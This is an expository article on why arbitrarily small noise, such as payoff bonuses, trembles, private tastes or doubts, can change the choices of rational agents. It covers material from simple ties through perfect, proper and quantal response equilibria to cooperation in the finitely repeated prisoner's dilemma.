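# Why arbitrarily small noise can change what rational agents do

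## Ties, noise and the jump at zero

In decision theory and game theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The agent assigns a number, called a payoff, to each outcome an action might have, then averages those numbers, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Real situations never fit this model exactly. People press the wrong button, letters get lost, and a payment of 10 turns out to be 10.01. Theorists call any such small departure noise, and write ε (epsilon) for its size, which can be made as small as one likes. Often, noise of size ε changes behaviour only a little, and less and less as ε shrinks. But since the 1970s game theorists have found many models in which behaviour under arbitrarily small noise is very different from behaviour under none.

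The simplest such model contains a single decision. A clerk grants or refuses an application. The applicant receives 100 if the clerk grants it and 0 otherwise. The clerk receives 0 either way. An action's *payoff gap* is its expected payoff to the agent who chooses, minus that agent's expected payoff from the best alternative. The clerk's payoff gap is zero, which is called a *tie*, and the clerk is *indifferent*. As Doody explains in *Risk-taking and tie-breaking* (2023), expected utility theory allows an indifferent agent to take either option or flip a coin.

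If the clerk earns an extra 0.001 for refusing, perhaps because a refusal needs one fewer signature, refusing becomes the only best action and the applicant gets 0 for certain. If the clerk earns the extra 0.001 for granting instead, the applicant gets 100 for certain. An extra billionth would have the same effect.

### The best payoff and the best action

If *t* is the bonus for granting, with a negative *t* meaning a penalty, the most the clerk can earn is max(0, *t*), which is continuous at *t* = 0. But the clerk's best action jumps there, from refusing when *t* < 0 to granting when *t* > 0. At *t* = 0, both actions are best.

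The same holds for any finite list of actions. Let *u*(*a*) be the expected payoff of action *a*, and let noise change every payoff by at most δ, so that the new payoffs satisfy |*u*′(*a*) − *u*(*a*)| ≤ δ. Then

|max *u*′ − max *u*| ≤ δ.

The action that was best before still has a payoff of at least the old maximum minus δ, so the maximum cannot fall by more than δ. It cannot rise by more than δ either, by the same argument with the old and new payoffs swapped.

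Whether noise can change the chosen action depends on the payoff gap between the best action and the runner-up. At worst, noise lowers the best action's payoff by δ and raises the runner-up's by δ, which narrows the gap by 2δ. The same action therefore stays uniquely best if the gap is larger than 2δ, so a gap of 1 is enough for any noise smaller than one half. When the two actions tie, the gap is zero and even arbitrarily small noise can determine which one is chosen.

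The general version is Berge's maximum theorem (Delatte, 2022, *Lecture 10. Berge's maximum theorem*). If payoffs and the set of available options vary continuously with some parameter, and the set of options is compact (as every finite set is), then the best attainable value also varies continuously. The set of best actions is only "upper hemicontinuous". Roughly, a limit of best actions is still a best action at the limit, but actions that were not best anywhere nearby may also become best there. For example, granting is not a best action when *t* is just below zero, but it becomes one when *t* reaches zero.

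Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, call this quantity the "action gap". Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, defines it so that it equals zero exactly at a tie. Reassuringly, the literature shows that if noise of size δ leads an agent to the wrong action, the true gap between the two actions was at most 2δ, so the agent loses at most 2δ by the mistake. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes a trade-off in which a larger gap makes a wrong choice less likely but increases the loss from it. According to *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), real damage occurs only when the gap is about the size of the noise and neither is small.

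Suppose the share of situations with a gap between 0 and δ shrinks in proportion to δ^α, for some positive α. Errors cause a loss only where the gap is at most 2δ, and each loss is at most 2δ, so the average loss shrinks like δ^(1+α), faster than the noise itself. Kolomeytsev proves a bound of this type for one family of learning methods and constructs a one-step case in which no better exponent is possible. Exact ties add nothing to the loss because the tied options are equally good.

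This analysis counts only the clerk's payoffs. The clerk's payoff gap does not include the applicant's 100, and no theorem about the gap limits that amount. The clerk loses at most 0.001 by making the wrong choice, but the applicant may lose the full 100, or a million if that were at stake.

### The same jump in a game

In a game, each player's payoff depends on what the others do. An action is a *best reply* if it gives the highest expected payoff against the others' behaviour. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best reply to the rest. It is *strict* if any player who changed strategy while the others kept theirs would get a lower expected payoff. A player may also use a *mixed strategy*, choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

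The clerk's office becomes a game if the applicant also has a choice: applying, which costs 10, or staying home, which costs nothing. The clerk's strategy is a rule for what to do if an application arrives.

| | Clerk grants | Clerk refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant applies | 90, 0 | −10, 0 |
| Applicant stays home | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The applicant's payoff comes first in each cell. If the clerk grants with probability *p*, applying yields 100*p* − 10 on average, so the applicant applies when *p* is above 0.1 and stays at home when it is below. For the clerk, every *p* is a best reply. The game therefore has a continuum of equilibria, none of them strict. They include one in which the clerk always grants and the applicant applies, and one in which the clerk always refuses and the applicant stays at home. The others involve mixed strategies.

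If the clerk earns 0.001 for each refusal, every equilibrium in which the applicant applies disappears, because the applicant expects to be refused and does not apply. If the clerk instead earns 0.001 for each grant, the equilibrium in which the applicant applies and the clerk grants becomes strict, even though the clerk gains only 0.001 by granting rather than refusing.

Approximate equilibrium survives such a change. An *ε-equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by changing alone. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove that if no payoff differs by more than ε between two games, every equilibrium of one is a 2ε-equilibrium of the other. The proof applies the 2δ argument to each player in turn. They also warn that small changes in payoffs can add or remove exact equilibria, as happens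 in the clerk's office. With 0.001 on refusals, "apply and grant" is still a 0.001-equilibrium, but the applicant stays at home in every exact equilibrium.

So an approximate equilibrium need not be near an exact one, as *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) points out in discussing the search for equilibria by computer. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) gives a sharper result, that however small the permitted gain, some games have approximate equilibria farther than a fixed distance from every exact one. The theorem on 2ε-equilibria therefore guarantees only that the old behaviour remains nearly optimal for each player, and exact optimisers may still abandon it.

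### Where ties come from

Two payoffs drawn at random from a smooth distribution have zero probability of being exactly equal. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, point out that the same is true in standard random utility models, where a person perceives each option's utility with some random error and chooses the option that seems higher. Indifference in these models is "thin", meaning that the slightest change in utility breaks it. One might conclude that ties are too rare to matter.

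Ties are nevertheless common in models, some by design and some by necessity. Mixed strategies are one source. Rasmusen (2005) analyses a game between a government that may give aid and a pauper who may look for work. The government always gives aid if the pauper works more than 20 percent of the time, never gives it if the pauper works less than that, and is willing to randomise only at exactly 20 percent. With aid, the pauper gets 2 for working and 3 for idling; without it, 1 for working and 0 for idling. The pauper is therefore indifferent when the government gives aid half the time. Each side is willing to randomise only because the other's behaviour creates a tie. A small bonus for giving aid would make the government always give it if the pauper kept working exactly 20 percent of the time. In this game, though, a slightly lower working rate restores the tie, so the equilibrium moves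 only a little.

Messages can also create ties. If "yes" and "no" have the same direct effect on the sender's payoff, and the listener will ignore both, the sender has no reason to prefer either. Ties also arise from events that never happen in equilibrium. When nobody applies, the clerk's rule for applications affects nobody's payoff, so all rules are equally good. Finally, people create some ties deliberately. An employer who wants an impartial clerk pays the same for both answers, and some designs for AI systems use the same idea.

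An older objection to thin indifference comes from Luce (1956), *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, which argued that people cannot tell utilities apart as finely as the theory requires. In Luce's example, quoted in Suzuki (2010), *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. But given 401 cups running from one cube to five, each a hundredth of a cube sweeter than the last, the person is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. Under Suzuki's corresponding rule, an agent prefers *x* to *y* only if the utility of *x* exceeds that of *y* by more than a fixed threshold, so indifference covers small differences as well as exact ties. A clerk whose threshold is above 0.001 does not notice a difference that small and remains as free to choose either option as before.

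With the band, an agent can be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, yet not between A and C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a strong tradition of treating full transitivity as a requirement of rationality. Small losses can also add up. The same entry recounts Warren Quinn's story of a man with a pain-giving device in his body, who receives $10,000 each time he turns it up by one imperceptible step and can never turn it back. He may end up in such pain that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to zero. If the band has a sharp threshold, the jump also remains, but it occurs at the edge of the band instead of at a gap of zero.

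Duffy and Smith tested whether people have such a band. They showed 113 subjects pairs of lines, paid them more for choosing longer lines, and told them that one line was always longer. When subjects had to pick a line and the difference was one pixel in 240, they chose the longer one in 49.7 percent of trials, no better than guessing. When they could also leave the choice to a coin flip, they did so in only 105 of 565 trials with that pair, and just one subject did so all five times. Telling subjects that the lines always differed probably discouraged them from using the coin. Even so, the results fit neither a thin line nor a fixed band. In the forced choices, accuracy rose gradually with the difference in length, to almost 99 percent at 30 pixels. A tiny bonus changes such a chooser's odds only slightly, without the abrupt jump it produces in agents who maximise exactly.

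### How noise gets in, and what it does there

Noise can enter through the agent's choice, as when the clerk means to write "refused" and writes "granted". It can enter through the channel that carries messages or observations, so that an application gets lost or arrives smudged. It can also enter through the payoffs, as the 0.001 does. It is hard to predict the effect of noise from where it enters, because noise at any of these points can set off quite different mechanisms.

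Noise most directly changes behavior by breaking a tie, as in the clerk's first decision. It can also give positive probability to an event that had none. In the game where the clerk earns 0.001 for each grant, it is still a Nash equilibrium for the clerk to have a rule of refusing everything and for the applicant to stay at home, because no application ever arrives and so the clerk never loses the bonus by refusing. But if the applicant applies by mistake with probability ε, which game theorists call a *tremble*, a rule of granting earns the clerk 0.001 × ε on average, while refusing earns 0. The clerk therefore switches to granting, which gives the applicant a reason to apply, so the equilibrium disappears for every positive ε.

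The remaining mechanism is a chain of inferences, which does not require a tie. In a strict equilibrium every player has a positive payoff gap, so by the 2δ rule small changes in payoffs do not change anyone's best action, provided that the others act as before. But a small doubt about what others know can change how they act. Suppose that one player would switch actions after some rare observation. A second player may have seen something that makes this observation likely, even if it was unlikely at first, and so switches too. The first player must then allow for the second's switch in more cases, and so on, until even players who have seen nothing unusual change their actions. Each of these switches is a complete change of action, although the doubt that started the chain was only of size ε, so noise can overturn even a strict equilibrium. The best-known example is the electronic mail game,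 in which two players can never fully confirm that a message got through.

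## Small mistakes and small differences in taste, 1973 to 1995

Noise in a player's own choices can be as simple as a slip of the hand. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, treated full rationality as the limiting case of a rationality that occasionally fails. In Selten's model, which van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, sets out in detail, a player suffers "momentary insanity" with a small probability ε at each decision. A player who intends the strategy *s* therefore actually plays

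(1 − ε)*s* + εσ,

where σ gives every available action some positive probability. Selten attributes σ to an unspecified psychological mechanism and assumes little else about it, except that mistakes at different decisions are independent. The players know about these trembles and take them into account when they choose what to intend. An equilibrium is *perfect* if it is the limit, as ε goes to zero, of equilibria of games with trembles of this kind.

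A game with two strategies for each player is enough to show the effect.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(Down, Right) is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets 0. Up and Down tie if the column player is certain to play Right. But if the column player plays Left by mistake with probability ε, Up yields ε on average and Down still yields 0, so the row player switches to Up. The column player switches to Left for the same reason, and both now get 1. Each player gains only ε by switching alone, so (Down, Right) is still an ε-equilibrium, but exact maximisers leave it. The choice of σ doesn't matter, because every σ puts some probability on Left, and any positive probability breaks the tie.

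Down is *weakly dominated* by Up, meaning it never does better and sometimes does worse. Van Damme reports that in a game where the players choose simultaneously, no perfect equilibrium uses a weakly dominated strategy. With two players, every equilibrium that uses no weakly dominated strategies is also perfect.

Selten was mainly concerned with games played in sequence, where a player loses nothing by making a threat that is never tested. In an example of van Damme's, player 1 can stay out of a market, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 3. If player 1 enters, player 2 can fight, leaving both with 0, or yield, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1. If player 2 plans to fight, player 1 does best to stay out, and player 2 loses nothing by the plan because it is never carried out. A tremble changes this, as it did for the clerk's rule of refusing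 everyone. If player 1 enters by mistake with probability ε, planning to fight lowers player 2's payoff by ε on average. To avoid that loss, player 2 plans to yield instead. Player 1 then enters on purpose, and player 2's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

### Which mistake is likelier

Selten's definition requires an equilibrium to survive only some sequence of vanishing trembles, not every one, and in some games the equilibrium that survives depends on which player is more likely to err. Van Damme describes a game in which player 1 can hand a decision to player 2, who chooses between an outcome that gives player 1 one unit and another that gives player 1 nothing. Player 1 can also keep the decision and face the same choice later. Without mistakes, both routes are worth 1 to player 1. If player 2 errs with probability β and player 1 errs at the later decision with probability α, handing over is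 worth 1 − β and keeping control is worth 1 − α. Player 1 therefore hands over the decision when she expects to be more likely to err than player 2, however small both probabilities are. This matters to player 2 because the good outcome gives player 2 two units after a handover and one unit otherwise.

Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, showed that some perfect equilibria fail a stricter test. His example gives each player in the two-by-two game a third strategy, here called Bad.

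| | Left | Right | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| Bad | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

Bad is weakly dominated, since Down does at least as well against everything the column player can do. Suppose the column player intends Right but plays Left by mistake with probability *a* and Bad with probability *b*. The row player's expected payoffs are then

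- Up: *a* − 9*b*
- Down: −7*b*

and the payoff gap of Up over Down is *a* − 2*b*. If both mistakes have probability ε, the gap is −ε and Down is the best reply. The game is symmetric, so Right is also the best reply to Down, and (Down, Right) is a perfect equilibrium after all. It stays one under any trembles in which Bad is more than half as likely as Left. A strategy that nobody has a reason to play has rescued an equilibrium that no tremble could support before.

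The game has another poor equilibrium, (Bad, Bad), which gives each player −7. Selten's test does remove this one, because Down and Bad both yield −7 against Bad, but any tremble towards Left or Right makes Down the better choice.

To remove (Down, Right) as well, Myerson restricted the trembles. In an *ε-proper equilibrium*, every strategy has positive probability, and any strategy that earns less than another, given what the other players do, has at most ε times the better one's probability. A *proper equilibrium* is a limit of ε-proper equilibria as ε goes to zero. Near (Down, Right), Left earns the column player almost as much as Right, while Bad earns about 7 less. The probability *b* of Bad is therefore at most ε times the probability *a* of Left, so Up earns the row player at least *a*(1 − 2ε) more than Down, which is positive for every ε below one half. The row player therefore moves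 to Up, which rules out (Down, Right) and leaves (Up, Left) as the only proper equilibrium.

Myerson proved that every finite game has at least one proper equilibrium and that all proper equilibria are perfect. Van Damme explains that a proper equilibrium of a game's payoff table also gives the same outcome as a *sequential equilibrium* in every sequential game that the table could represent. In a sequential equilibrium, every planned action is optimal, given reasonable beliefs, even at decisions that nobody expects to reach.

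### Whether costlier mistakes are rarer

Myerson's reason for the restriction is that people try harder to avoid mistakes that would hurt them more. This is plausible for a pilot or a surgeon, but it fits poorly with mistakes caused by momentary insanity, which need not depend on the person's interests. In a 1988 theory that van Damme also describes, Harsanyi and Selten assumed that all mistakes are equally likely. Then (Down, Right) survives in the three-by-three game, because equally likely mistakes make Down better by ε. Whether the payoff is 0 or 1 therefore depends on the relative frequency of two mistakes that almost never happen.

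Myerson's condition is also very strong, because it depends on the order of the losses but not on their size. If one mistake loses 0.001 more than another, it must be at most ε times as likely, just as if it lost a million more. Someone may accept that people rarely drive off cliffs without believing that they almost never confuse a loss of 5.000 with a loss of 5.001.

A different objection is that a surprising move may not be a mistake. Van Damme adapts an example from Elon Kohlberg in which player 1 can take a sure payoff of 2 or give it up to play a second game, where both players choose simultaneously. In the second game, one coordinated outcome gives 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the other reverses these payoffs, and failing to coordinate gives both players 0. In one proper equilibrium, player 1 takes the sure 2 because player 2 is expected to hold out for the outcome that gives player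 2 the 3. If player 1 unexpectedly gives up the 2, giving in to player 2 afterwards (which yields 1) is a smaller mistake than insisting (which yields 0), so on Myerson's ranking player 2 should expect player 1 to give in. But a player 1 who planned to give in would have done better to take the 2, so the only sensible reason to pass it up is to aim for 3. A player 2 who reasons this way should concede, which makes passing up the 2 profitable and destroys the equilibrium.

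Theorists call this *forward induction*, and it is a serious problem for any theory that explains all unexpected behaviour as slips. It shows that ranking slips is the wrong method when the unexpected move has a good explanation, but it does not show that damaging slips are common.

Much of the later work keeps the ranking but treats it as a matter of belief. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) characterise both perfect and proper equilibrium in terms of individual decision theory, so one can accept either concept without supposing that players actually make mistakes. *Extended Proper Equilibrium* (2021) extends the comparison across players by requiring everyone to regard a tremble that doesn't lower one player's payoff as more likely than a tremble that lowers another's. This restriction matters only with three or more players. All these concepts assume the ordering of rare events as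 part of rationality rather than measuring it.

### Small private differences in taste

Harsanyi had proposed another source of noise in 1973, one that involves no mistakes, to address a problem with mixed strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time. But heads and tails then give each player the same expected payoff, so neither has a reason to keep to exactly one half.

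Harsanyi supposed that each player's payoffs include a small private component. Let a matcher get an extra ε*x* for showing heads, where *x* is drawn evenly from between −1 and 1 and only the matcher knows it. The other player has a similar private *y*. If the opponent shows heads with probability *q*, the matcher's payoff gap for heads over tails is

4*q* − 2 + ε*x*.

At *q* = ½ the gap is ε*x*. A matcher with a positive *x* strictly prefers heads, and one with a negative *x* strictly prefers tails. Exact indifference requires *x* = 0, which has probability zero. The same is true of the opponent. Neither player randomises, but an observer who cannot see their private tastes sees each play heads half the time. The mixed strategy describes what others can predict about a player. Van Damme makes the point in terms of beliefs: a player may follow a fixed rule while opponents can only assign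 probabilities to what that rule will produce.

The result does not require tastes to be symmetric around zero. Suppose that every matcher likes heads a little, with a bonus spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, while the other player's taste for heads is spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. If the opponent showed heads exactly half the time, all matchers would show heads, and the opponent would exploit this by showing tails. In equilibrium the opponent shows heads about 48.8 percent of the time, so a matcher's payoff from heads is about 0.05 lower than from tails, before counting the bonus. Matchers with a bonus above 0.05 still choose heads and the rest choose tails, so matchers show heads 50.1 percent of the time. Their shared liking for heads hardly changes their own behaviour and lowers their opponents' frequency of heads by just over one percentage point. As all the tastes shrink towards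 zero, both frequencies converge to one half.

Harsanyi's *purification theorem* generalises this. For a suitable game and small enough independent shocks to payoffs, each equilibrium of the original game has exactly one counterpart in the game with shocks. Players can use pure strategies in that counterpart, and the frequencies with which others expect them to take each action converge to the original equilibrium as the shocks vanish. The shocks mean that a player almost always has a single best action, but they barely change the overall pattern of play. In the first section, the clerk's choice jumped because there was no opponent whose behaviour could shift to restore the tie.

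The theorem covers only *generic* games, which are almost all games when payoffs are drawn at random. More precisely, every equilibrium must be *regular*, which roughly means that the equations defining it still have exactly one solution nearby when the payoffs change slightly. Van Damme notes that every strict equilibrium is regular and that a regular equilibrium leaves no best reply unused. (Down, Right) in the two-by-two game is therefore not regular, because Up is also a best reply to Right and nobody plays it.

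Private tastes rule out (Down, Right), just as trembles do. Suppose each player has a slight taste for one strategy or the other, with either equally likely. A row player's gain from choosing Up over Down is the probability of Left plus the player's taste for Up. That probability cannot be negative, so every row player with a taste for Up chooses it, and at least half of row players choose Up. By the same argument, at least half of column players choose Left. Before tastes are counted, Up is then worth at least 0.5 more than Down, and Left at least 0.5 more than Right. These gaps outweigh any small taste, so everyone plays (Up, Left).

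Games of this sort have probability zero under random payoffs, but the games people write down are not random. Van Damme warns that the theorem may have limited value for games in which players move in sequence, because almost any such game produces a table with built-in ties, like the row of the clerk's table in which the applicant stays at home. *(Ab)using Indifference* (Barton, 2026) studies a popular class of exceptions that includes many models of communication.

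Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, apply independent shocks to each possible ending of a sequential game. They start with games in which players see all earlier moves and payoffs have no accidental ties. If no player moves twice along the same path, only the plan found by reasoning backwards from the end survives. When a player does move twice, the results are less clear-cut. A game that van Damme discusses helps show why. Player 1 can take $1 or pass. If player 1 passes, player 2 can take $2 or pass, and if player 2 also passes, player 1 can take $4 or pass. Whoever takes the money leaves the other with nothing, and if both always pass, each gets $3. Player 1 would take the $4 at the last move, so player 2 would take the $2 before that, and reasoning backwards therefore leads player 1 to take the $1 at once.

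Suppose player 1 occasionally has an unusually strong feeling about one of the endings. A player 1 who passes at the start may dislike ending the game so early and plan to take the $4 later, or may be very fond of the shared ending and plan to pass again. Player 2 gains by passing only if the chance of a second pass is above two thirds. Even if both kinds of player 1 are arbitrarily rare, player 2's best reply depends on how common each kind is relative to the other. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe prove that some equilibria that violate backward reasoning can therefore survive arbitrarily small shocks. Every surviving equilibrium still leads to the same outcome as backward reasoning, and can differ only in what would happen after a surprise. If each player's shocks follow the same distribution at every ending, only the backward-reasoning plan survives. Harsanyi's approach thus raises the same question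 about rare tastes that Myerson's raised about rare mistakes.

### Choosing better actions more often

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, kept the noise at a fixed size instead of letting it shrink to zero. Their players choose strategies based on relative expected payoff, with some error, and assume that everyone else does the same. A *quantal response equilibrium* is a fixed point of this process, where players' responses to a set of choice probabilities produce those same probabilities.

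The most common version uses the logit formula. With two actions, the probability of choosing one of them is

1 / (1 + exp(−gap/λ)),

where the gap is its payoff gap over the other and λ > 0 measures the noise in the same units as payoffs. With λ = 0.01, a gap of 0.05 gives a probability of about 0.993 and a tie gives 0.5. A gap of 0.001 gives 0.525. For the clerk, a bonus of 0.001 for refusing instead of granting changes the chance of a grant from 52.5 to 47.5 percent, where an exact maximiser would go from 100 percent to zero. Applying still pays for the applicant in either case, since it costs 10 and brings nearly half of 100.

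The jump is now a steep slope. At a tie, the probability rises at a rate of 1/(4λ), which is 25 per unit of payoff when λ = 0.01. When λ = 0.0001, a bonus of 0.001 raises the probability to 0.99995. The probability depends on the size of the bonus relative to the noise λ, so the result depends on the *order of limits*, meaning which of the two goes to zero first. If the bonus goes to zero while λ stays fixed, the clerk becomes equally likely to choose either option, but if λ goes to zero while the bonus stays fixed, the probability that the clerk chooses the option with the bonus approaches 1.

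Wolpert, Harré and colleagues explain in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2018) that the logit rule also arises if one adds random noise with a double exponential distribution to each option's payoff and lets the player maximise exactly. An observer therefore cannot tell a player who makes mistakes from one with slightly unusual tastes. Wolpert and colleagues point out that researchers chose this distribution because it makes the calculation easy. They derive the rule instead from the principle that one should assume no more information about a player's choice than the data support.

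The logit rule also makes mistakes rarer when they lose more payoff, but how much rarer depends on the size of the loss. With λ = 0.01, an action whose payoff is 0.001 lower than another's is about 10 percent less likely, whereas Myerson's condition would make it vanishingly rare by comparison. In the three-by-three game with the same λ, a column player who faces Down gets nearly equal payoffs from Left and Right, and about 7 less from Bad. The player therefore chooses Left about half the time and Bad essentially never, so (Down, Right) cannot last. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the error goes to zero, and that in generic games this process selects a single one.

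An equilibrium can change abruptly even when each player's response is smooth. Wolpert and colleagues study a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. As each player's noise varies, the number of logit equilibria changes between one and three. At the points where it changes, an infinitesimal adjustment to the noise can make behaviour jump, and restoring the old noise level may not restore the old behaviour.

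A simpler coordination game shows how this happens. Two players each choose A or B and get 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.25, the game has one stable equilibrium in which both choose A about 98 percent of the time and another in which both do so about 2 percent of the time. Suppose the players start in the second equilibrium and both receive a gradually rising bonus for choosing A. At first each chooses A slightly more often, which makes A slightly more attractive to the other. When the bonus reaches about 0.27, they choose A roughly 15 percent of the time, and this equilibrium disappears. Any further increase, however small, makes both choose A more than 99 percent of the time. If the bonus is then removed, they still choose A about 98 percent of the time. Each player's response to the payoff gap is smooth throughout, and the jump occurs because the two responses reinforce each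 other.

### What the experiments can tell

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the logit model to several sets of laboratory data. *Doing statistical game theory*, a guide to such calculations, works through one of these, from Jack Ochs's experiment on matching pennies with unequal stakes. Many others have since fitted the model to laboratory games, and Wolpert and colleagues describe the results as successful. In the logit model, players make a mistake less often the more it reduces their payoff, so one might take this success as evidence that real people do the same.

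That inference is weaker than it looks, because *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that, without further assumptions about the noise, quantal response equilibrium can account for any distribution of behaviour in any game of this form. For example, suppose Up is worth 0.5 more than Down, but the player's private taste adds 1 to Down nine times in ten and subtracts 9 from it the rest of the time. The taste averages zero, yet the player chooses Down, the worse action, 90 percent of the time. A model that allows such tastes can fit data equally easily whether costly mistakes are common or rare.

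Defenders of the model answer by restricting how players respond. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games*, a chapter on the general theory, requires "regular" response functions. Among other things, this means that players are always more likely to choose an action with a higher expected payoff. The chapter uses matching pennies with unequal stakes to show that this requirement alone strongly restricts which data the model can fit, even without a particular formula for the noise.

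Suppose the matcher gets 9 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, the opponent gets 1 whenever the coins differ, and every other payoff is 0. In the Nash equilibrium, the matcher still shows heads half the time, which keeps the opponent indifferent, and the opponent shows heads only 10 percent of the time. If both players are regular, the matcher must show heads at least half the time. If the matcher showed heads less often than that, the opponent would do better with heads and show it more than half the time. Heads would then be much better for the matcher, who would show it more than half the time, a contradiction. The opponent therefore shows heads at most half the time, but at least 10 percent of the time, since otherwise tails would be better for the matcher. These bounds exclude four fifths of all possible pairs of frequencies. Logit players with λ = 1 would be well inside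 the bounds, with the matcher showing heads about 89 percent of the time and the opponent about 31 percent.

A good fit within such bounds is evidence that people make costly mistakes less often, because data outside them would have counted against that view. But the fit tests the view together with the assumption that players correctly anticipate each other's errors. Choices without an opponent avoid this complication. In Duffy and Smith's line-length experiment, subjects made steadily fewer errors as the difference between the lines grew, which also raised the money at stake. But a larger difference is easier to see, so subjects may have erred less for that reason and not because an error would have cost them more. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to raise the payment per pixel while keeping the lines the same.

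## Small doubts that spread through a chain of reasoning, from 1980

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, use these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two rational players therefore both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

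Repeating the game can discourage defection, since a player who defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. This deterrent fails if both players know that there will be exactly 100 rounds, because they can then reason backwards from the end, as in the previous section's game for $1, $2 or $4. Both will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to hold back in round 99, and so on to the first. This *backward induction* leads them to defect in every round and end up with nothing, in a game that could have given each of them 200.

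Defecting in the last round gains a full 1, so the argument does not depend on a tie. But it is a chain of a hundred steps, and from 1980 onwards game theorists found several small changes that break the chain.

### A small gain spread over many rounds

In 1980 Roy Radner dropped the assumption that players pursue every gain, however small. He applied the idea to a market with a few competing firms, but Mailath and colleagues illustrate it with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect from then on. The only profitable departure from this plan is to defect in the last round, when the other player can no longer respond. That gains 1, which is only 1/*T* per round in a game of *T* rounds. With 1,000 rounds, the plan is a 0.001-equilibrium in average payoffs, and the players get 2 in every round.

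Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, point to another result of Radner's, from 1986. Suppose the other player will cooperate through round *k* and defect from then on. The best reply is to start defecting in round *k*. A player who instead cooperates until the other defects loses 1 in round *k* by not defecting and another 1 in the next round by cooperating alone, for a total of 2, however long the game and whatever the value of *k*. But a player who defects too early loses 2 for every round of cooperation this prevents. A player who doesn't know when the other will defect therefore risks much less by waiting than by defecting first.

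The result depends on whether the number of rounds stays fixed as ε shrinks. In a game of fixed length, cooperation disappears once ε is smaller than 1/*T*. Mailath and colleagues prove that, in any finite game, if ε is small enough, the only non-randomised plans that remain are those found by exact backward induction. Radner obtained cooperation for arbitrarily small ε by letting the number of rounds grow as ε shrank.

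Mailath and colleagues also question when a player should measure the gain. Seen from the first round, a gain of 1 in round 1,000 looks negligible, because the player either averages it over the whole game or gives less weight to distant payoffs. But when round 1,000 arrives, the gain is 1. If each player's plan must be within ε of the best at every decision, with payoffs valued at the time of that decision, the players defect throughout for any ε below 1, however long the game. Mailath and colleagues show that the plans that pass this stricter test and do not randomise are exactly those that would be optimal at every decision in some game with nearly the same payoffs in each round. Radner's cooperation fails the test, so slight errors in the payoff table cannot explain it; it requires players who judge the whole plan from the start and then keep to it.

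Radner also considered a compromise in which players average their payoffs over the remaining rounds. With ε = 0.01, they can cooperate until about 100 rounds are left, after which a gain of 1 averages more than ε per round.

### A small chance of tit-for-tat

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) kept both players exactly rational but made one of them, Column, slightly unsure about the other, Row. Column believes that, with a small probability δ, Row can only play *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous move. Otherwise Row is an ordinary rational player, and Row knows which is the case.

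If a rational Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, both players know from then on that Row is rational. Backward induction then applies, so they get 0 in every remaining round. Row can therefore gain at most 3 by departing.

Row's gain from continuing to copy depends on what Column can secure. Suppose *n* rounds remain, Column believes with probability *q* that Row plays tit-for-tat, and Column has just cooperated. Column could cooperate until Row first defects, and defect from then on. This yields 2*n* against tit-for-tat and at worst −1 against a rational Row, so in any equilibrium Column expects at least 2*qn* − 1. A player who uses tit-for-tat never ends up more than 4 behind the opponent, so Row can expect nearly as much by copying Column. With a *q* of 1 percent and 1,000 rounds to go, copying yields at least 20 less a few units, while defecting yields at most 3, so a rational Row behaves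 exactly like tit-for-tat.

Kreps and colleagues calculate that, with the payoffs above, Row is certain to copy as long as more than 5/*q* + 2 rounds remain, which is 502 rounds when *q* is 1 percent. Column learns nothing about Row during this time, because both kinds of Row do the same thing. The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on δ but not on the length of the game. For a doubt of 1 percent the limit is about 1,600, so in a game of two million rounds the players cooperate more than 99.9 percent of the time.

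These limits are higher than they need to be. Kreps and colleagues point out that when tit-for-tat is certain and the payoffs are slightly different, one of their formulas allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although Column should defect only in the last one. As in Radner's case, though, the game must become longer as the doubt shrinks if cooperation is to survive. If the game's length is fixed and δ is small enough, the players defect almost all the time.

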